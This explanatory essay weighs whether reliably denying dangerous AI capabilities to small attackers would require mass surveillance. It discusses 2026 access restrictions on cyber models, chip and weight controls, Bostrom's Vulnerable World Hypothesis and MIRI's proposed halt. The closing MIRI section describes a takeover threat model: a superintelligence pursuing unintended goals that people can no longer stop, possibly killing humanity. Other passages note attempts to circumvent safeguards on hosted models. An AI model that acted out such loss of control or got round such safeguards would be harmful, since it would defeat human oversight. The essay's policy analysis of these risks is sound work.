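# Surveillance and Concentrated Power as the Price of Reliably Denying AI to Attackers

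## What denying AI to attackers means, and why small attackers make it hard

AI denial is the policy of allowing only approved actors to have AI systems with a given dangerous capability. Its advocates usually call it nonproliferation, a word from nuclear arms control. They worry most about AI that can help someone with little training make a pathogen, and AI that can break into the software that runs power grids, water plants and hospitals. The main alternative, outmatching, lets attackers obtain dangerous AI and relies on defenders staying strong enough to beat them.

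Denying AI to attackers requires an authority that watches for dangerous AI projects and decides who counts as approved. If it can find every dangerous project, it can also see much of what everyone else does with computers. How much it has to see depends on whom it must stop. States and leading AI laboratories are few, and their facilities show up on satellite images. Small actors (individuals, criminal groups, terrorist cells, minor firms) are harder to find because there are many of them and their footprint, meaning the chips, power, money and people that an inspector could notice, may be close to nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a similar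 group with AI assistance could do far worse.

### Withholding a model, and releasing the tools

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a clear example of denial in April 2026 when it kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. The model could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Only selected organisations received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not a trusted partner, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders was worth the restricted access.

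Two months later the US government itself restricted access to AI models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

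The best example of outmatching is an older one, the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Each break may point to a flaw that an attacker could use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained the advantage because they used the same tools and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a while in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

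Much current practice mixes the two. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches. Restricting access in this way gives defenders time to strengthen their systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim of its access programme as getting frontier AI to trusted defenders before attackers deploy theirs at scale. Such a scheme can succeed even if the capability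 eventually leaks. The dispute over surveillance concerns permanent denial, which fails if the capability leaks.

### What an authority can withhold, and whom it must watch

Controls would most obviously start with chips, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, aided by tamper-evident cameras and firmware that reports a chip's position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. This scheme would monitor factories, sellers and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would also have inspectors check what the chips are doing, starting with whether they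 are running an existing model or training a new one. It measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and leaves runs below a set threshold unmonitored. Neither scheme would need to monitor private homes, as long as a dangerous project requires a building full of chips.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it without the developer's knowledge. While the weights are only on a company's servers, monitoring can focus on the company and its staff. Hendrycks and colleagues propose background checks, tight limits on access to the weights, and sharing information about dismissed employees who posed high security risks. They want security strong enough to stop terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. They think keeping out the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign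 researchers on whom American companies depend. These measures stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download what is called an open-weight model. An authority that still wanted to deny the model to attackers would have to search for copies on private individuals' computers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

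Algorithms are harder to control because they spread through papers, conversation and people's memories, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the core techniques are already well known. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes how governments could control new algorithms by banning particular lines of research and monitoring AI researchers' computers and research activities to check compliance. This would mean watching individuals who may own no unusual equipment.

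Controls on expert labour affect the same people, but restrict the researchers themselves rather than their ideas. A government can vet them, bar them from certain jobs or limit their travel. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a purge of foreign staff as self-defeating, though they describe a researcher at a US company who visits their home country, a US adversary, and is pressed by officials to disclose research ideas before leaving. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters of strong controls would accept limits on researchers' movement between countries and, if not, where they would stop.

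Access to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own machines and answers requests over the internet, is the easiest thing to withhold, but withholding it from attackers means watching customers. A know-your-customer check requires the seller to find out who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. OpenAI considers identity, trust, risk and intended use before it admits anyone to Daybreak, its programme for security work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* also lists monitoring, approved-use limits, legal attestations and, for individual accounts, a hardware security key. The burden falls mostly on the virologists and security testers who need the dangerous capability, while people who never ask for it hardly notice. These checks work only as long as no equally capable model is available elsewhere without them.

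Controls become more intrusive as the things they must cover get smaller. Factories and large data centres are few and commercial, so inspecting them intrudes little on private life. But if a dangerous project can run on a few ordinary machines with published weights and methods, the only option left is to inspect private individuals.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether that happens depends on what the policy targets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy analyst Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, however cheap that ability becomes.

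The projects regulators must watch under the two targets change in opposite ways over time. The best models take more and more computing power to train, so under a frontier target regulators watch projects that keep getting larger and easier to see. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so under a fixed-capability target they have to watch smaller and smaller projects. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a nuclear bomb drops every year. At first inspectors would track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She estimates that an AI capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

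Misuse by small actors usually falls on the fixed-capability side, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and that model stays good enough when better ones appear. A state that wants to outpace a rival needs the best model or something near it. Toner therefore regards export controls on chips as useless against someone who stacks eight of them in a basement, but as a realistic way to limit how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier cluster may contain. An argument that chip controls work against one of these targets is not evidence that they work against the other, and people debating the controls often switch between the two.

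The timing of events in 2026 fits her account. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a similarly capable model had arrived. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with open weights, after a delay of two weeks according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Trusted defenders had used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In a test of attacks on the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). In another trial, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned known flaws into a working exploit with 20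 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing, a project too small for data-centre inspectors to pick out.

Anthropic's tests deserve some caution because it competes with Z.ai and its staff worked in isolated environments, which differ from the conditions of a real attack. But two government bodies measured a similar lag for the previous model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found it comparable on narrow cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the same comparison for cyber capabilities generally. This lag covers only the time until a capability can be downloaded. Running it on a cheap machine, such as the laptop in Toner's account, becomes possible later.

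Hacking fits the fixed-capability label less neatly than disease does. When defenders patch a browser, breaking into it takes more skill, so last year's model may no longer be good enough. Some people have told Toner that the frontier is therefore what matters, because whoever has the newest model can defend against anything older. She grants that this will work to some extent in some cases. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason why it often will not. Chrome receives frequent updates, but the software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, sometimes because the system can never stop running and sometimes because the vendor has gone out of business. An old model stays useful against such systems, and human bodies take even longer to protect.

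### What "reliable" demands

Small attackers make denial hard because there are many of them. Suppose that N attackers each try once to obtain a dangerous system, and that an authority stops each attempt with probability d. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of them is d^N.

| Attempts (N) | Chance of stopping all, at d = 0.99 | Expected number that get through, at d = 0.99 | d needed for a 90% chance of stopping all |
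|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | about 0.99 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | about 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | about 0.9999 |

The values of d and N here are invented for illustration. An authority that stops 99 attempts in 100 has about a 90% chance of stopping all of ten attackers. Against 1,000 attackers, it would let about ten through, and to have the same 90% chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 9,500. Each tenfold rise in the number of attempts cuts the tolerable miss rate by a factor of ten. Lowering the miss rate also tends to put more innocent people under suspicion.

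The result depends on three assumptions: attempts are independent, every attacker has the same odds, and a single success is catastrophic. Independence is the weakest of these, because a company's leaked weights are available to everyone, and a published trick for getting round a safeguard works for whoever reads it. If a system stops every attacker 99% of the time and otherwise stops none, each attacker still faces a 99% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all 1,000 is also 99%, far better than in the table. When the system fails, however, all 1,000 get through. In reality, a few attackers are also much more skilled than the rest, which lowers the chance of stopping everyone, because for the same average d that chance is highest when all attackers are equally easy to stop.

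The assumption about catastrophe matters most for policy. It fits a contagious pathogen reasonably well but fits most cyberattacks badly, since a hospital or even a regional grid can recover. An attacker who has the AI also may not have the weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill, and that governments can make each of those harder to get. To use made-up figures, if such obstacles defeat 99 of every 100 attackers who get past the denial system, a system with d of only 0.99 gives about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 attempts. Without those obstacles, the same chance would require enough surveillance to raise d to 0.9999.

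Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on several layers of defense and don't claim that any one of them is perfect. They say their chip firmware would lower the expected number of working smuggled chips. For hosted models they combine filters, refusal training, monitoring and customer checks, and they cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts at circumvention before one succeeded. But an attempt there may be a single typed request, and one determined person can make thousands, so this record may not be comparable to the 0.9999 in the table. The hosted-model safeguards also don't apply to an open-weight model, so an attacker could bypass all of them by using one of equal ability.

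### The main positions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a technology ever lets a handful of people destroy civilisation, reliable protection will require policing everywhere that can stop almost any such act before it happens. It will also require a world order able to sustain that policing. He leaves open whether such a technology exists.

A second camp would prevent the dangerous systems from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition of states cap the size of training runs, locate and monitor AI chips, and restrict some research. The restrictions would cover research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) or that would undermine the agreement. The proposal focuses mainly on frontier AI, but its research limits would also apply to individual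 scientists.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to guard chips, weights and access, and to leave ordinary people alone. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, so dangerous capabilities in those fields should not spread freely. They propose denying these capabilities to terrorists and small pariah states, and deterring great powers with the threat of sabotage.

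Toner would use limited delay to gain time to work on defences. She calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She thinks that trying to prevent misuse by denying access indefinitely would be ineffective and would harm freedom. She does not promise that adaptation will be fast enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run. But they fear that a government that tries to sustain denial will need ever more power over what people may build, publish and research, and that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat the policy anyway.

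## Bostrom's argument that some technologies require constant policing

The best-known argument for watching everyone comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and is only partly about AI. Bostrom asks what a civilisation would have to do if it discovered a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck.

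The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. As Bostrom states it, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

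The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
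- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Those few are the apocalyptic residual.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates his argument mainly with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

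Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could then try to remove the ingredients. Eliminating metal would mean giving up civilisation. The government could ban glass and seize batteries, but old shards would lie around for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the government would punish possession of the ingredients harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot, and would use paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario.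 In the pessimistic one, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom calls this danger a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy to use it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts this would qualify. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years.

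Surveillance of individuals matters much less for the three other kinds of vulnerability in Bostrom's typology. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states gain both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them, as they would if a nuclear first strike became safe for whoever launched it. In Type-2b, many people each profit from a slightly harmful act, as with a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 is an accident nobody could reasonably foresee, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In a note, Bostrom describes AI as a possible source of the Type-2a problem, through a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Watching private citizens would do little to prevent such a race. He thinks stronger domestic control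 could even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations.

### The size of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,200 people in a world of about 8.2 billion. He cites no survey or count. He bases the figure on the general observation that people vary so much that, for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, somebody will choose to do it. Possible motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

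The figure counts people with the will to do it, and many of them would lack the skill or patience for a difficult project. It is therefore fair to doubt that 8,200 people threaten the world today. This is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because a Type-1 technology is by definition easy enough for some of them to use.

How reliable the policing has to be depends heavily on how many people one attacker can kill. Bostrom's 15% threshold comes to about 1.23 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,230 successful attackers if each killed a million people, 123 at ten million deaths each, 13 at a hundred million, and only two at a billion. Suppose all 8,200 tried once and the police stopped 99% of them. At ten million deaths each, the remaining 82 would kill 820 million people, which is below the threshold, but at a hundred million each they would far exceed it. For a pathogen that could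 devastate the world after a single release, a 90% chance of stopping all 8,200 would require the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 78,000, if the attempts were independent.

### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help only a little.

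Halting technological development completely would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing things. Bostrom considers that unrealistic, and he thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. He does favour differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he thinks researchers should avoid work on enriching uranium with lasers and should improve systems for spotting disease outbreaks. This could allow time for a defence to be developed, but it does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection even after both technologies have matured.

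The numbers above limit how much changing people's motives could help. A residual of 4,100 people could still reach the threshold even if each attacker killed only a million. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. He treats each tenfold increase in destructiveness as about equally likely, because nobody knows how powerful a future black ball would be. One way to reproduce his result is to suppose that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band between one and the full size of the residual. Halving the residual then removes only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one band. If there are three bands, the risk falls by 10%, and if there are six, it falls by 5%. Screening people's motives would help more in the early years of a technology, when only specialists in a few laboratories could use it.

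Bostrom also considers narrower measures. Censorship might delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but others can rediscover it. Deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them. Making one laboratory more cautious does not stop a terrorist.

Bostrom thinks that restricting materials, by contrast, works very well against some threats. It is part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or too much of the economy depends on them, as in the easy-nukes story, where the material is window glass.

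That leaves policing and governance. Policing alone would not be enough, because someone could release the pathogen in a single state that declined to watch its citizens. Bostrom says other states would have grounds for complaint even if the refusal came from a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A world government is one way to close the gap, though he notes that in theory a superpower strong enough to impose the policing on every other state could also close it.

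Put together, the argument for constant policing goes like this:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. At some point it will put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, using knowledge and materials too widespread to withdraw.
3. Some of those people will use it, and no threat of punishment will deter them.
4. No available defence will keep the damage tolerable.
5. So civilisation avoids devastation only if states can intercept nearly every attempt, and every state does so.

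Bostrom draws this conclusion only for a world in which such a technology appears, so someone can accept all his reasoning and still think that ours is not such a world.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate very intensive surveillance, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software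 blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. Encryption would not protect people from the system, since the cameras could see what they typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom writes that if the cost of continuous monitoring fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), or about 0.8% at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom does not say which measure he used, but his estimate is roughly right by either.

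The $140 is harder to check because it is hypothetical and Bostrom does not break it down. Human review could use up most of it. If the AI flagged each person once a week and an officer spent ten minutes on each alert, review would take almost nine hours per person per year. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $87 of the $140, and the world would need around 40 million full-time officers. With one alert per person per year, it would need about 760,000. So the system is affordable only if the AI rarely flags innocent behaviour, and it also has to miss almost no real attacks. Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would probably save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but this too assumes that it works as intended.

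False alarms are also a problem for a cruder option Bostrom mentions, which is to imprison anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. If one person in a million is a plotter, a warning sign would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else to raise a person's probability of being one to 1%. Even then, the police would lock up about a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support that ratio after losing several cities. He also suggests a milder version of the tagging scheme, in which only people on a list of heightened concern would wear the tags.

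Bostrom considers building a policing system before the danger appears and leaving most of its powers unused, because a reliable system would take many years to set up and the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. He admits that building the system in advance would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could use it for oppression simply by switching it on. Technical safeguards might reduce this danger, for example by requiring several independent parties to approve each use and by showing officials only the information they need. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work in practice. A careful project begun in calm times might also pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

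### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and could let a ruling ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, because nobody would be free to try an alternative.

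He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these costs. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason becomes stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. Other considerations might outweigh it, but he leaves them outside the paper. He suggests that it might be prudent to begin with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and tighter know-your-customer rules for their suppliers.

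Critics often misread Bostrom as an advocate of the Panopticon. His paper is partly responsible, because its policy summary states with little qualification that general protection against such inventions would need worldwide real-time surveillance, and he says almost nothing about how to weigh the downsides. The astronomer Ćirković, who would much prefer other remedies, defends him on this point in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, saying that the measures Bostrom discusses become more intrusive only in proportion to the threat.

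### Whether a black ball exists

The most direct reply is that no such technology will ever appear. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Roughly, it holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks many people in science and technology assume this without having argued for it, as he did for most of his life. He now takes the opposite possibility seriously.

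Nielsen doubts this because people usually cannot see a dangerous possibility until they understand the science behind it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones, but magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet. The example proves nothing about Earth, but it shows how a civilisation with a long record of safety could be one discovery away from ruin.

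Humanity's record of invention is not very reassuring either. Suppose people have made 100 million inventions, none of them a black ball, and that each carried the same small independent risk. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on that risk at about three in 100 million, with 95% confidence. At that limit, the next 100 million inventions would have about a 95% chance of including a black ball. The record is also consistent with a risk of zero.

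This reply is an objection to the premise that mass destruction will become easy. Bostrom's conditional claim could still be true, but its condition would never be met in a friendly world. Nielsen doubts that ordinary testing can settle the matter, because the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies. People can only judge how plausible it is from what they know about things like fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

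### Whether a defence could arrive in time

A black ball might also have an antidote. Better vaccines, masks and air filtration could make a pathogen much less dangerous without surveillance. Nielsen's general reason for taking this possibility seriously is that a technology's danger depends on everything around it. Fire does much less harm in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of the people exposed to it.

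Bostrom can accept all of this. He says a period of vulnerability ends when protection against the technology becomes reasonably affordable. A pathogen that existing vaccines could contain would never have been a Type-1 vulnerability. His conditional claim therefore still holds, but partly because of how he defined the condition. The claim gives no guidance about a technology until someone has shown that defences against it are inadequate, which is usually the point in dispute.

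Some people would go further and speed up invention generally so that antidotes arrive sooner, but this helps only if it also speeds up manufacture and distribution, or if it reliably brings the antidote well before the weapon. The argument for it is that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, making more discoveries at once raises the chance that the two appear together. But even if scientists discovered a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, the attacker could be ready first. An attacker has to use the pathogen only once, in one place, while the defenders have to manufacture the vaccine and get it to billions of people.

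### Mapping technologies and shrinking the residual

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gave up too early on steering technology and on changing motives. He objects to treating invention as a blind draw from an urn, because new technologies build on older ones. He argues that researchers should therefore be able to map which technologies lead to which, find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. He says a driver who knows nothing about engines might think a broken car hopeless, but a mechanic has a mental map of the parts and knows which ones tend to fail.

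Such a map would weaken the premise that dangerous knowledge will eventually spread. Bostrom already allows for some foresight when he recommends slowing particular lines of research, so the disagreement is about how much foresight is possible. The bigger difficulty is that a map of the easiest routes to mass destruction would be useful to attackers. Its makers would also face Szilard's problem of having to explain the danger to persuade others to stay away from it. A secret map might help a government direct funding, but it would do little to stop someone who found the same route independently.

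Ćirković's other objection is that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a Chinese astrophysics student, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and suffers persecution herself. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. If real people respond similarly, surveillance could produce more of the attackers it is supposed to catch.

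This is a serious challenge to the idea that constant policing would make the world safe, but its strength depends on numbers that Ćirković does not have. If surveillance stops half of all attempts, it gains nothing when it also doubles the number of people who try. If it stops 99%, the number of attempts would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. So the effect would matter most for a mediocre system that is oppressive enough to make enemies but fails to catch many of them. Ćirković's evidence is a novel and a body of scholarship on totalitarian nihilism, and neither shows how much the residual would grow. He accepts that something like the Panopticon could still be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

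### Whether a surveillance state would prevent catastrophe

Bostrom claims that a vulnerable world would need constant policing. His second claim, which is easier to attack, is that constant policing and effective global governance would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities.

To deliver what Bostrom wants, the system has to be highly effective, cover the whole world and stay in the hands of people who use it to prevent catastrophes. Each of these conditions could fail. If the system misses too many attacks, people are watched without being adequately protected, and they may also neglect other defences because they feel safe. If some countries stay outside it, an attacker can go there. And having the power to prevent disasters does not give a government a reason to do so. Governments regularly subsidise things that harm the public because some influential group benefits. A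 world government would also want to stay in power, which might lead it to persecute opponents, block harmless inventions that threatened its position and develop terrible weapons for its own use.

This objection is stronger than a complaint about lost privacy because it concerns catastrophic risk, which the system is meant to reduce, so even someone who thinks survival outweighs liberty has to answer it. Bostrom concedes part of it in his notes, where he says that stronger policing or global governance could in theory raise a civilisation's total vulnerability. He imagines a regime whose AI police let it kill much of its own population without fear of revolt. His claim that some technologies require constant policing still holds, since a bad government's failure to stop attacks does not show that anything else would have stopped them. But if the only available surveillance states are likely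 to cause disasters of their own, a vulnerable world might be safer without one, even though it would remain vulnerable.

Nielsen asks whether better design could avoid this choice. He suggests a research programme on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible. He is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives and often face no effective competition. He does not offer a design, so for now he can only hope that the policing Bostrom argues for could do less harm to freedom than it seems.

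### What would have to be true of AI

Under Bostrom's argument, AI in the hands of small actors would justify constant surveillance only if three conditions held. The first is that everything an attack requires is widely available, including the materials and equipment that a biological attacker needs besides the AI. If any of these remains scarce, a government can control the scarce item instead of watching everyone, and this approach worked for uranium. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies should synthesise DNA for customers, so that people do not own the machines. His argument for universal surveillance applies only where no such bottleneck remains.

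A single use would also have to be catastrophic, or so easy that many smaller attacks added up to a catastrophe. Contagious pathogens fit this condition much better than cyberattacks do. Bostrom notes that far more people are willing to attack computers than would be willing to use nuclear weapons, and that cyberattacks do much less damage. Many AI-assisted hackers could make life more expensive and unpleasant without coming close to killing 15% of humanity or halving world output for a decade.

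Finally, there would have to be no adequate defence, and no prospect of one soon enough to wait for. If vaccines, masks and air filtration could keep the toll from any release well below Bostrom's threshold, his argument would give no reason to make people wear cameras around their necks, however widely the AI had spread.

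## The case for a worldwide halt with monitoring of chips and researchers

The most detailed plan for broad monitoring comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which worries less about terrorists than about AI developers. The team wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and then for a coordinated halt. The team's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature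 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out how a halt would work.

### Why a single failure would be too many

MIRI's team mainly fears loss of control, in which a superintelligent system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and people can no longer stop it. This differs from misuse, in which the AI does what a harmful user wants. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read from them what the system will try to do in a new situation. The team thinks a superintelligent system could drive humanity extinct on purpose, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

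Bostrom's argument about easy weapons depends on an apocalyptic residual. In MIRI's argument, a well-meaning company could cause the disaster by accident, so an authority would also have to stop people with no bad intentions, and screening for extremism would achieve little. Threats of punishment should work much better than they do against Bostrom's residual, since most AI researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison.

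A terrorist who gets AI help with a pathogen still has to make it, and vaccines or quarantine may limit the deaths. The team thinks humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented disaster of this kind, but doubts that it could recover from losing control of a superintelligence. The team therefore wants a stricter commitment than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. In a note to the draft agreement, the team compares the danger of even one superintelligence built outside that agreement to the danger of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

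Near-perfect reliability is less far-fetched here than against small actors, because few projects could try to build a superintelligence. As long as that takes thousands of chips, an authority might face ten capable projects instead of 1,000 small attackers, and could tolerate a miss rate about a hundred times as high.

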